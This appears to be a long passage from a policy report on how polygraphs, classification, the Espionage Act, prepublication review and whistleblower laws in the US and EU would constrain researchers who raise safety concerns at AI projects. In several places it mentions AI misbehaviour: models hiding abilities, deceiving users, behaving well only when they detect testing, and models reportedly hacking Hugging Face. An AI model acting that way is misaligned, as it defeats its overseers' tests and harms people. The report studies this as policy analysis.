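The Department of Energy kept polygraphs but cut the programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The scientists who objected had some advantages that objectors in secret programmes often lack. They could argue about the polygraph in public without revealing nuclear secrets, outside experts could check their claims, and the laboratories badly needed them.

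AI researchers are also hard to replace, and they could use the same published evidence. But a limit like the Energy Department's would spare fewer of them. Most people at a weapons laboratory do not need access to its most sensitive secrets, whereas a national AI project might consist of a few hundred core researchers, nearly all of whom would need such access.

At one point the CIA had several hundred cases of bad polygraph results that it could not resolve, and the officers involved were in practice suspended, sometimes for years. The council took this from a commission led by William Webster, a former FBI director, which described "a devastating effect on morale".

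### The leak hunts of 2025 and 2026

Since early 2025, several US agencies have used polygraphs to look for people who talk to journalists. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's chief of staff announced a leak investigation that would include polygraphs of employees and could lead to prosecution of leakers, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Pete Hegseth targets news outlets, leakers as defense secretary* (2025). The FBI began its own tests in April.

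Some of the FBI's polygraph questions had little to do with state secrets. Examiners asked some staff whether they had spoken negatively about the bureau's director, Kash Patel, according to a New York Times report summarised in Firstpost's *FBI’s polygraph purge*. Michael Feinberg, a senior agent in Virginia, said he was threatened with a polygraph over his friendship with Peter Strzok, whom the FBI had fired after he sent messages critical of Trump. Feinberg resigned without taking the test, The Independent reported.

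In May 2026, news broke that the FBI had ordered polygraphs for more than two dozen members of Director Kash Patel's security detail and other staff. The Atlantic had recently published allegations that Patel drank excessively, which he denied and sued over. He told the Senate, "I don't order any polygraph tests," but people familiar with the tests told The New York Times that he had ordered them, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FBI Director Kash Patel targets press* (2026).

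The Pentagon's polygraph tests that August were closer to ordinary protection of secrets. Investigators asked about 50 military officers and civilians on the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, whether they had given journalists unauthorised information, including about a munitions shortage caused by the war with Iran. According to TheWrap's *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (2026), a Pentagon spokesman said that securing classified information was critical to the safety of the country and its troops. Iran would certainly have wanted to know about the shortage, but American voters might have wanted to know about it too.

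A test like this is more likely to find a leaker than routine screening is to find a spy. If one of the 50 was the source, and the test was as accurate as in the council's example, it would have an 80 per cent chance of catching that person at the stricter threshold, but about eight innocent colleagues would also fail. Anyone who failed would have roughly a 1 in 11 chance of being the source, compared with a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy for anyone who failed in the council's screening example. A question about one leak is also clearer than a question about a whole career. A foreign intelligence service may have trained its spy to beat the test, but an engineer who called a reporter out of conscience has probably had no such training.

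Some agencies want to use polygraphs more widely. A Pentagon plan reported in October 2025, which officials had not yet approved, would have introduced random tests for about 5,000 people. In November 2026, the Justice Department chief of staff gave political appointees 48 hours to admit leaking and warned that those who did not might face a polygraph, McHardy reported. A department spokesperson defended the warning, saying leaks could endanger the public and disrupt prosecutions.

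People with powerful connections have sometimes avoided polygraphs. *White House orders Hegseth to stop polygraphs on Pentagon staff* (Macias, 2025) reports that the White House made Hegseth stop one round of tests in 2025 after one of his advisers complained about possibly having to take one. ProPublica (2025) reported polygraph waivers for senior FBI staff, including the deputy director, Dan Bongino. The FBI denied that any of them had failed a test. On an AI project, a safety researcher is less likely than an executive to know someone who can get a test stopped or waived.

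### Software that looks for deception

As of July 2026 the Pentagon had also been preparing AI tools that analysed text, voices and faces to estimate people's trustworthiness, according to declassified slides and earlier official statements described in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026). When Sternstein asked about critics' concerns, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency said its current polygraph research did not use generative AI, large language models, facial expressions or voice analysis. The agency did not address other models on the slides, which researchers had been developing to detect "deceptive speech" in spoken and written language.

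Critics told Sternstein that such tools lacked scientific support and could compound the polygraph's errors. Because spies are rare, most of the people that software flagged would be innocent, as with the polygraph. An examiner needs hours with one employee, whereas a program could score everyone's work messages every day. On a project with 1,000 innocent staff, a program that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day would produce about 365 false alarms a year. Staff who argue about safety in writing would also give the program more text to analyse.

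### Deterrence and admissions

Supporters' best argument for polygraphs, which they can make while accepting most of the evidence on accuracy, is that the prospect of a test deters spying and leaking and that some examinees admit things they would otherwise have hidden. The council thought both effects likely. It cites 8,784 Pentagon counterintelligence examinations, of which 290 produced a significant reaction or substantive information, though that count does not show how many of those examinees had done anything serious.

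The argument about admissions is the stronger one, because an investigator can check a confession against other evidence. The council found surprisingly little research on deterrence. It also calculated that three polygraphs during FBI agent Robert Hanssen's 15 years of spying for Moscow would probably not have exposed him before he had done considerable damage. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraphs while spying for Moscow. Drawing on 27 years at the CIA, O'Neill (2026) argues in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* that the tests are "more theater than fact".

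Even if polygraphs are poor at detecting lies, they can still deter people, though not necessarily the people they are meant to deter. A worried engineer who is unsure whether a disclosure is lawful lacks a professional spy's training and foreign government support, and may decide not to report a danger at all. Deterrence also depends on people believing that the test works, and AI researchers may be harder to convince than most because they routinely deal with false positives in their work.

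## Classification: disclosure as a crime, and silence after leaving

An engineer who reports a dangerous model today is almost never disclosing a state secret. The information belongs to the company, and an employee who reveals it risks dismissal, a lawsuit and, if the disclosure amounts to theft of trade secrets, prosecution. Classification, the legal marking of information as a state secret, would make many more disclosures criminal. The duty of secrecy would also last for life, even for employees who had resigned in protest.

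### When the government can classify AI research

Most American classification rests on a presidential order, *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), which sets four conditions. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or come from work done by or for it. It must fall into a listed category, such as cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, or scientific and technological matters relating to national security. And the official must be able to identify or describe damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The level depends on the expected damage: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

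The ownership condition protects private AI research. Suppose a company uses its own money and computers to train a model that can design a new pathogen. An official could easily name a category and describe the damage, but the government did not pay for the work, carry it out or own the result. Under the order, the official cannot classify the work merely because it is dangerous.

"Control" is the loosest of the terms. A 1995 White House order defined it as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to information, and the 2009 order kept that definition. A company that shows a finding to an agency should therefore keep the right to talk about it, because the company originated it. But the agency's own analysis of the finding is government information, which the agency can classify.

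### Contracts

A contract is the simplest way to meet the ownership condition, because whatever a company produces for an agency can qualify. This requires the company's agreement, but no new law and no separate consent from its researchers. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 offers developers help with vetting, as well as "joint security research and development" that companies could not undertake alone. The government would have a good claim to classify the results of that research.

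Under Obama's order, a contractor's employee who produces something they believe needs classification must also protect it as if it were classified and send it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide. A researcher on a classified project who found that a model was hiding its abilities might therefore be unable to ask an outside expert about it for a month. Anyone who summarises classified material must carry its markings over to the new document, so a memo arguing against a release would become partly classified if it cited the model's score on a secret test.

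The classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities is a test of this kind. Under the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the NSA director consults other officials and then decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models.

In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objected that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives Congress's audit office no role. She also cited news reports that the administration had asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body, to stop publishing its assessments of models. She acknowledged that there is a reason to keep a benchmark secret, because publishing it would show adversaries which attacks the government can detect.

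In mixed projects, it would be harder to tell what is classified. A company might train a general model with its own money and then adapt it for an intelligence agency. The agency could probably classify the adapted version and its test results, while the original stayed unclassified. If testers found that the adapted model deceived its users, and suspected that the fault came from the original, they might need official permission to warn the colleagues who sell the original to the public.

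### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can apply to research that the government did not fund and does not own. When someone applies for a patent, defence agencies may inspect the application. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the patent office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but agencies can renew it repeatedly. Inventors under an order can ask for compensation. Roughly 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s.

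In 1978 the patent office imposed such an order on a cipher device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It withdrew the order within months, after protests from Davida and from his employer, the university, which wanted him to publish.

The Act would not cover most of the important information at an AI developer because it depends on a patent application. A developer that wants to hide a training method from competitors can choose not to file one, and a finding that a model is dangerous is not normally an invention. But if a company did apply for a patent on a training method and received an order, anyone who knew of the order could commit a crime by disclosing "material information" about the method, which might include its dangers.

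### Secret from birth

The rule for information about nuclear weapons is stricter. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about these weapons is classified from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked in a government laboratory or seen a secret document. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed a bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

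The Act already covers some of what AI models produce. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that prints instructions for a nuclear weapon may well be communicating restricted data, even if it assembled them from public sources. If the developer keeps the weights to itself and can filter the answers, perhaps only the answers are secret. If it publishes the weights and users can extract the design from them, the weights might be secret from the moment they encoded the design during training.

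This rule could apply to a safety tester who has no government contract. Someone who got a chatbot to produce a workable weapon design would be holding restricted data as soon as the text appeared. Emailing it to a physicist to ask whether it was accurate could count as communicating it. The Act punishes only people who intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that the information will be used to do so, so a careful tester should be safe from conviction. But the attorney general can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law, and the best-known case of that kind gives testers reason for concern.

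In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland used interviews and public information to write an article for the magazine *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued, arguing that the article was dangerous because it set out certain concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren reluctantly blocked publication while the case continued. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would curtail press freedom, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war. Zhang and Henderson read the ruling as almost taking the publisher's "reason to believe" for granted once the government had shown that the information could do harm.

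No higher court decided whether Warren was right, because the government dropped the case after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter that September containing much the same information. *The Progressive* then published the article. The leading authority for applying the born-secret rule to a private citizen's own work is therefore one trial judge's preliminary order, which does not bind other courts. Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" that courts would hold developers liable for nuclear information their models assemble from public sources. That seems too confident given a single untested ruling.

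A similar rule for AI would be easier to challenge. A hydrogen bomb design has little civilian use and is fairly easy to define, while the methods that make a model dangerous may also make it good at chemistry or programming. A law that made all such methods secret from the moment they were created would cover thousands of people in ordinary jobs. It could also make it illegal for a researcher to share private notes about a flaw, even if no official had read them.

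### What Congress has introduced

As of early December 2026, no bill in Congress appears to apply a born-secret rule to AI. The closest proposals would give agencies more access to models and leave the existing classification system in place.

Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) as S. 5061 on 21 July 2026. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Violations would cost at least $100,000 a day. The bill would also create a government test site where outside experts could examine models before release, but it would limit what they publish "to the extent necessary to protect classified information" or companies' proprietary information. Independent researchers might therefore get much better access to a model but have less freedom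 to write about it.

Other bills focus on testing and security. The ATOMIC Act, introduced later in July, would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced models for nuclear risks, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). S. 2938, a Senate bill listed by Congress Docket, would set up a wider evaluation programme in the same department. The Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act would have the NSA write guidance on preventing theft and sabotage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. Each bill could bring more AI developers into contact with classified information, but none of these descriptions includes a power to declare private research secret from the start.

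### The pause on code-breaking research

The executive branch has gone further through requests to companies. In December 2026 Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The report, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relied on two anonymous sources. They said the NSA was considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive work of this kind and to give the agency a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

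The agency had a serious reason. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had told the government they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work. Someone who learns of a weakness in a widely used cipher can exploit it at once, while replacing the cipher across banks, phones and government networks takes years. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

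Reuters' two sources described frustration among AI researchers and cryptographers. One said the pause in AI-enabled encryption research had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. The other said some non-American cryptographers might see their own work classified and then be forbidden to read it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, predicted that foreign companies would do the research instead. In *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, Wheatley (2026) also quotes his complaint that outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA's code-breakers or its defenders are making the decisions.

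The 2009 order does not appear to let the NSA classify a mathematical result that a company produced entirely on its own. Cryptology is a listed category, but the ownership condition still applies. The agency would need the company's agreement, a new law or another legal tool, such as the export controls that briefly shut off Anthropic's models in June. An informal request avoids the legal question and leaves a researcher with no official decision to challenge. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models in a similar way, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", though he considers the handling of the encryption problem sensible.

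*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported a joint public statement by the NSA and two other government offices that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, and the NSA urged operators of sensitive government networks to change their encryption faster. Officials can therefore choose to disclose a danger without explaining how to exploit it.

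### From broken contract to crime

An employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement can argue in court that the contract should not protect a company that is endangering the public, though a judge may disagree. The Espionage Act of 1917 does not allow the defence that a disclosure served the public.

The Act predates the modern classification system. Its main section on leaks makes it a crime to wilfully give information "relating to the national defense" to someone not entitled to receive it. A classification marking is strong evidence that information qualifies, though not conclusive. If the leak is spoken and involves no document, prosecutors must also show that the speaker had reason to believe the information could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Knowing about almost any real flaw in an American military AI system would help some foreign nation.

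The Act also applies to people who are not spies. Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, gave satellite photographs of a Soviet shipyard to a British defence magazine, and in 1988 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction. When Daniel Ellsberg stood trial for copying the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, the judge did not let him answer his own lawyer's question about why he had done it. The judge later dismissed the case because of government misconduct. Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst, gave a reporter documents about drone strikes. His reasons were not a defence to the charge, but the judge could consider them in sentencing him, and in 2021 he received 45 months in prison.

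A separate section makes it a crime to disclose classified information about the codes and ciphers of the United States or any foreign government, and expressly includes publication. If the NSA found a lawful way to classify AI research on cryptography, that section could apply to a researcher who published one of the results.

| Source of the duty | How information becomes secret | Maximum prison term for disclosing it |
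|---|---|---|
| Company confidentiality agreement | The employee signs a contract | None for the breach alone; ten years if it amounts to theft of trade secrets |
| Invention Secrecy Act | The patent office issues an order | Two years |
| Executive Order 13526 | An official classifies government information | Usually ten years for each count under the Espionage Act; far more for helping a foreign government |
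| Atomic Energy Act | Automatically, on creation | Ten years with reason to believe it will injure the country; life with intent to injure it |

Prosecutors would have a weaker case if the information had come only from a private developer. Courts have generally limited "national defense" information to things the government itself keeps closely guarded, and a company's unclassified test results may not qualify. The risk would rise sharply once the same tests took place under a classified contract. An employee who moved between commercial and government projects could find that two similar conversations carried very different penalties. (The law does leave some official listeners open to people with secrets, including cleared inspectors general.)

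### How a warning becomes a secret

A safety finding often describes what an agency wants to protect. A safety researcher might report that a model can find the weak point in the control software of a power station, and give this as a reason to delay release. An intelligence officer would read the same finding as a description of a weapon and a vulnerability, which may reveal that the United States has both. An agency could classify the finding in good faith, even if nobody wanted to silence the researcher.

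Leaving out the technical details may not keep a disclosure from being classified. Obama's order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that meets the usual conditions for classification. The government made a similar argument against *The Progressive*. A careful safety report combines scattered observations to show a pattern, so a more convincing report is more likely to be classifiable.

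The order partly remedies this by requiring authors to mark which portions of a document are classified and, where practicable, to put a small amount of secret material in a separate annex so that more people can read the rest. A report could then state openly that a model had failed a test of control, while the annex described the test. But someone still has to decide whether the failure itself is secret. Agencies make many such decisions in advance, in classification guides that tell staff how to mark each kind of information. The official who approves a guide must be senior or have responsibility for the programme concerned, so the head of an AI project might approve the rules on whether its failures are secret.

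### The ban on hiding mistakes

The order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency. In principle, this would protect many dissenters. If a project ignored a failed safety test, its leaders could not lawfully classify a memo about it to protect their reputations.

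In practice the rule depends on motive. A document about a failed test usually contains something an adversary would like to know, so an official can cite that as the reason for classifying it, whatever their other motives. The order also tells officials not to classify information when there is significant doubt about the need, but it states that this creates no right anyone can enforce in court.

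*United States v. Reynolds* (1953) shows how hard it is to check such claims. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, saying it would reveal military secrets, and the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. When one victim's daughter obtained the declassified report around 2000, it described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment. An appeals court still declined to find fraud by the government in 2005, because even minor details about the aircraft might have been sensitive at the time. The case concerned a privilege that the government claims in lawsuits, not classification, but a bad motive is equally hard to prove in both.

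Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, people who lawfully hold classified information can challenge its status. Agencies must offer review by an impartial official or panel, tell challengers of their right to appeal to an interagency panel, and protect them from retribution. A researcher inside a project could use this process to get a safety finding declassified, if there were time, but the order does not entitle challengers to publish while they wait for an answer. An outside expert who has never seen the document has no standing to challenge its classification. Congress acknowledged the wider problem of overclassification in 2010 by passing the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* mentions.

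### Leaving with secrets

After resigning, most employees are free to discuss the opinions they formed at work. People with access to classified information sign a government agreement before they receive it, and they remain bound by that agreement for as long as the information stays classified. Those cleared for the most restricted intelligence also agree to prepublication review, which requires them to submit relevant writing for government approval before they publish it. Daniel Kokotajlo could refuse OpenAI's exit agreement at the cost of his equity, but someone leaving a classified project would already be bound by the agreement they signed at the start.

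The leading case is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a CIA analyst, served in Saigon until the city fell in 1975. He thought the agency had abandoned Vietnamese who had worked for it. He resigned and, in 1977, published *Decent Interval* without submitting the manuscript for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still ruled 6–3, without hearing oral argument, that Snepp had violated a position of trust by skipping the review, and ordered him to hand over everything he had earned from the book.

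Snepp had a duty to submit his book for review even though it contained no secrets, and the same duty could cover a free essay that an AI researcher wanted to put online. Losing royalties would hardly trouble that researcher, but a court can also order someone to comply with the review before publishing, and anyone who ignored the order could go to jail for contempt.

In 2019 five former officials of the intelligence agencies and the military sued to limit the system, arguing that the agencies' rules were too vague, gave reviewers too much discretion and set no firm deadlines. One of them, Mark Fallon, had waited months for the Pentagon to clear his book about the abuse of prisoners. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), a federal appeals court in Virginia relied heavily on *Snepp*, found the rules reasonable and upheld the dismissal of the case. The Supreme Court declined to hear it the following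 year.

Reviewers clear many books that criticise the agencies, and authors who are refused can go to court, where judges examine the agency's reasons but defer to detailed explanations. The review system's weakness is clearest when a manuscript embarrasses people who can influence the review. In 2020 Ellen Knight, a career official at the National Security Council, concluded after months of work that a memoir by John Bolton, a former national security adviser, no longer contained classified information. A political appointee then reviewed it again and disagreed. Knight later alleged that White House officials had pressed her to support their effort to block the book.

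Delays in prepublication review would hurt an AI researcher more than they hurt most memoirists. A warning about a model due for release in three weeks would be of little use if the review took three months. The procedure for challenging classification would not help, because Obama's order excludes documents that an author must submit for prepublication review.

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, may spread these duties beyond full-time staff. It directed officials to begin forming a strategic reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help with national security problems. Members who received classified information would still be bound by the duty of silence at their universities and companies. An academic who had often criticized AI developers might then have to ask officials whether an article on the same subject was safe to publish.

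### What Rotblat could not tell his colleagues

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944 as part of the British team. He had agreed to work on the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. When he learned late that year that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb, he asked to leave.

Rotblat described his departure forty years later in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985). James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him that security officers had a thick file of evidence that he was a spy. They suspected him of planning to return to Britain, join the air force and parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. Rotblat could disprove most of it, and he was able to leave on condition that he did not discuss his reasons with his colleagues. He told them that he was worried about his wife, who had been trapped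 in Poland. He left on Christmas Eve and later heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

The essay is Rotblat's own account, written long afterwards, and historians have questioned some of its details. If it is broadly right, security officers limited his influence more by restricting what he said than they could have by keeping him there against his will, where he might have argued with his colleagues. Nearly seven months before the first test, one of the physicists thought the bomb's original purpose had gone, and the people still building it did not hear this. Some might have agreed with him. But Rotblat thought that most of his colleagues had few moral scruples and were content to leave the decision to others, so an open resignation might have changed little.

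A researcher leaving a classified AI project today could usually explain why to colleagues with the same access. Telling anyone else would be riskier if the reason were a test result. A public statement that a project had become reckless, made without evidence, would sound much like the complaints that Platformer found thin in 2024. Rotblat later campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for that work, but the public already knew that the bomb existed when he began.

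### No rival to join

Rotblat returned to a post at the University of Liverpool. AI researchers who leave over safety have often gone to a competitor, where they can continue the work under managers they trust more. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned, publicly criticised the company's priorities, and joined Anthropic the same month. The old employer loses talent when this happens, so the possibility of such a move gives staff some influence even when they stay.

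One argument against a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence is that it would leave dissenters no rival employer. Anyone who quit would have to leave the frontier of the field and might be unable to use what they had learned. Joining a foreign laboratory would risk prison. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, tentatively argues against such a project, partly because it would concentrate power.

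Supporters of a merger can answer that rivalry is one reason companies ignore their safety staff. A manager who is told that a release is dangerous can currently reply that a competitor will release something similar next month. In a single project, that excuse would apply only to foreign rivals. The project would also have nowhere else to hire from, so it could not easily replace fifty of its best researchers if they refused to continue. That might give a large group more power than it has now, but it would do little for one person acting alone, and compartments would make a large group harder to organize.

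The effect on employees would depend on how much of the technology the state classified. Governments keep the designs of bombers and submarines secret without taking over the companies that make steel or generate electricity. If the state classified only the military uses of AI, most researchers could still leave for an open company and describe their general concerns. If it also classified the base models and training methods, nearly every job at the frontier would carry the same lifelong duty of secrecy, regardless of how many employers there were.

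## Whom staff could lawfully tell, and what would protect them

The officials whom staff may lawfully warn, and any consequences for an employer that retaliates, depend mostly on who employs the staff and which agency, if any, is paying for the work.

A hypothetical researcher works at an organisation that wants a new model to take over much of its AI research. The organisation has written a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument relies on tests in which the model never tried to sabotage its work. The researcher finds signs that the model can tell when it is being tested, so its good behaviour in those tests may be weak evidence of how it would behave otherwise. Her managers read her memo, add some monitoring and decide to go ahead in three weeks. Nobody has lied, and no statute plainly forbids the decision.

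### At a private company

Suppose she works in California for a developer with very tight security but no classified contracts. The state's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, bars developers of the largest models from retaliating against certain employees for reporting dangers, or adopting any rule or contract that prevents such reports. According to the text at FindLaw, these employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A security policy that banned all contact with outsiders would need an exception for the attorney general and federal authorities.

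She must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model evading its developer's control. Her worry is of the right kind, but she would need grounds for thinking that what she fears could do that much harm.

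The other ground, a violation, is easier to prove if one has occurred. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and no frontier developer may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The company in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, which misdescribed its test results, would probably be breaking California law now. The researcher's managers, however, haven't misdescribed anything. They might have broken their framework, but the company wrote it and may have kept it vague.

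The law also protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. A safety researcher should qualify, but an engineer who notices a safety flaw while speeding up training may not. An older California statute does protect any employee who reports a suspected violation of law. Late amendments narrowed the group the newer law covers, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

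At a large developer, she could report through the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires. She would need only a good-faith belief to use it, a lower standard than reasonable cause, according to the California Legislature's summary of the act. If she went to the attorney general, her report would be exempt from the state's public records law. The attorney general may share it with the federal government or other state bodies, but must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and national security when doing so, according to Counsel Stack.

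The act did not cover the incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This gap may exist because the act counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

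If the company fired her, she could sue, and it would have to pay her lawyers if she won. She would need to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. This rule favors employees, but motives are still hard to establish. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

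Federal law adds little protection for an employee who reports a danger that breaks no rule. Wilson and colleagues note that the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets employees give trade secrets to government officials or a lawyer without liability. But the disclosure must be made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and this employee does not clearly suspect one. Securities law protects people who report that a company has misled its investors, but that will not help her if the company never promised investors that its models were safe.

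### The bill before Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill much of this gap. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors anywhere in the country, whatever their role. They could report to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act. A successful claimant would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and damages. No contract could waive these rights.

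The bill also covers reports of weak security that could let someone steal an advanced model. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about poor security might have qualified, but the document he sent to three outside researchers would not have.

Senators introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026, also includes whistleblower protections. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

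The bill contains no clause on classified information. It covers reports of dangers to national security, but protects only a "lawful act" of reporting. Giving classified test results to an official without a clearance would normally be unlawful, so the bill would not protect it. The list of recipients seems to include any member of Congress, but whether an employee could give a member those results would depend on other secrecy rules.

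Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. If no law has been broken, the bill would protect the researcher only if she reported such a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Her managers read her memo and added some monitoring, so they could argue that they responded appropriately and that the law therefore did not protect her.

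The group also wants Congress to protect outside evaluators, unvested equity and employees on visas, as well as some disclosures to the public after official channels have failed. Although it campaigns for AI whistleblowers, it would exclude classified information from that last protection.

Delay could matter as much as the wording. Claims would start at the Labor Department under procedures borrowed from aviation law. Wilson and colleagues report that the department's investigation of one Boeing whistleblower's complaint took nearly four years. The AI bill would let a claimant seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Even that wait would end long after the model in the example had gone into use.

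### In the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can report inside the company or to a public authority, and the European AI Office runs a channel for anonymous tips. An authority must normally give a substantive reply within three months, or six in justified cases. If an employee shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm at work, the employer must prove the two were unconnected.

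The directive goes further than American law in two ways that would help the researcher. It protects disclosure to the public if official channels have failed to act in time, or if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest. An unsound safety case might also breach the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. She could argue that tests are not an adequate assessment if the model detects that it is being tested.

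The EU whistleblower directive protects an employee in Paris or Dublin much better than one in San Francisco. The San Francisco employee could send the EU's AI Office a tip about a model sold in Europe, but would struggle to use the directive against an American employer who fired them. Protection is also narrower for secret government work, because the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place.

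### On a classified contract

If the researcher's company trains the model for the Energy Department under a classified contract, SB 53 may help her less, because its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity of the federal government. But she gains the protection of a federal statute, 41 U.S.C. 4712, which bars reprisals against employees of contractors and subcontractors. A similar law, 10 U.S.C. 4701, covers Pentagon contracts.

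She may go to an inspector general, a member or committee of Congress, Congress's audit office, the officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement, or a manager who handles misconduct. The statute covers reports of gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, violations of law related to the contract, and the same "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety as the law on retaliatory clearance decisions. Its wording does not require the danger to come from the contract. Read literally, it may already protect staff at any AI developer with federal contracts who report a dangerous commercial model, though a court might insist on some connection to the contract.

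Courts have interpreted the danger test mostly in cases about federal employees. *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008) concerned the chief of the US Park Police, whom the government had fired after she told a newspaper that she had too few officers. A federal appeals court told reviewers to weigh how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. Harm that could occur only under speculative or improbable conditions does not count. The chief won her job back in 2011, more than six years after losing it.

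The test is easier to apply to understaffed parks than to unfamiliar technology. If a flaw has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an accident that kills 100,000 people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths. A faulty machine certain to kill ten people has a far lower expected toll, but a judge could more easily call it a specific danger. The researcher has test logs and an argument about what they mean, but she doesn't have a reliable figure even for the probability of an accident.

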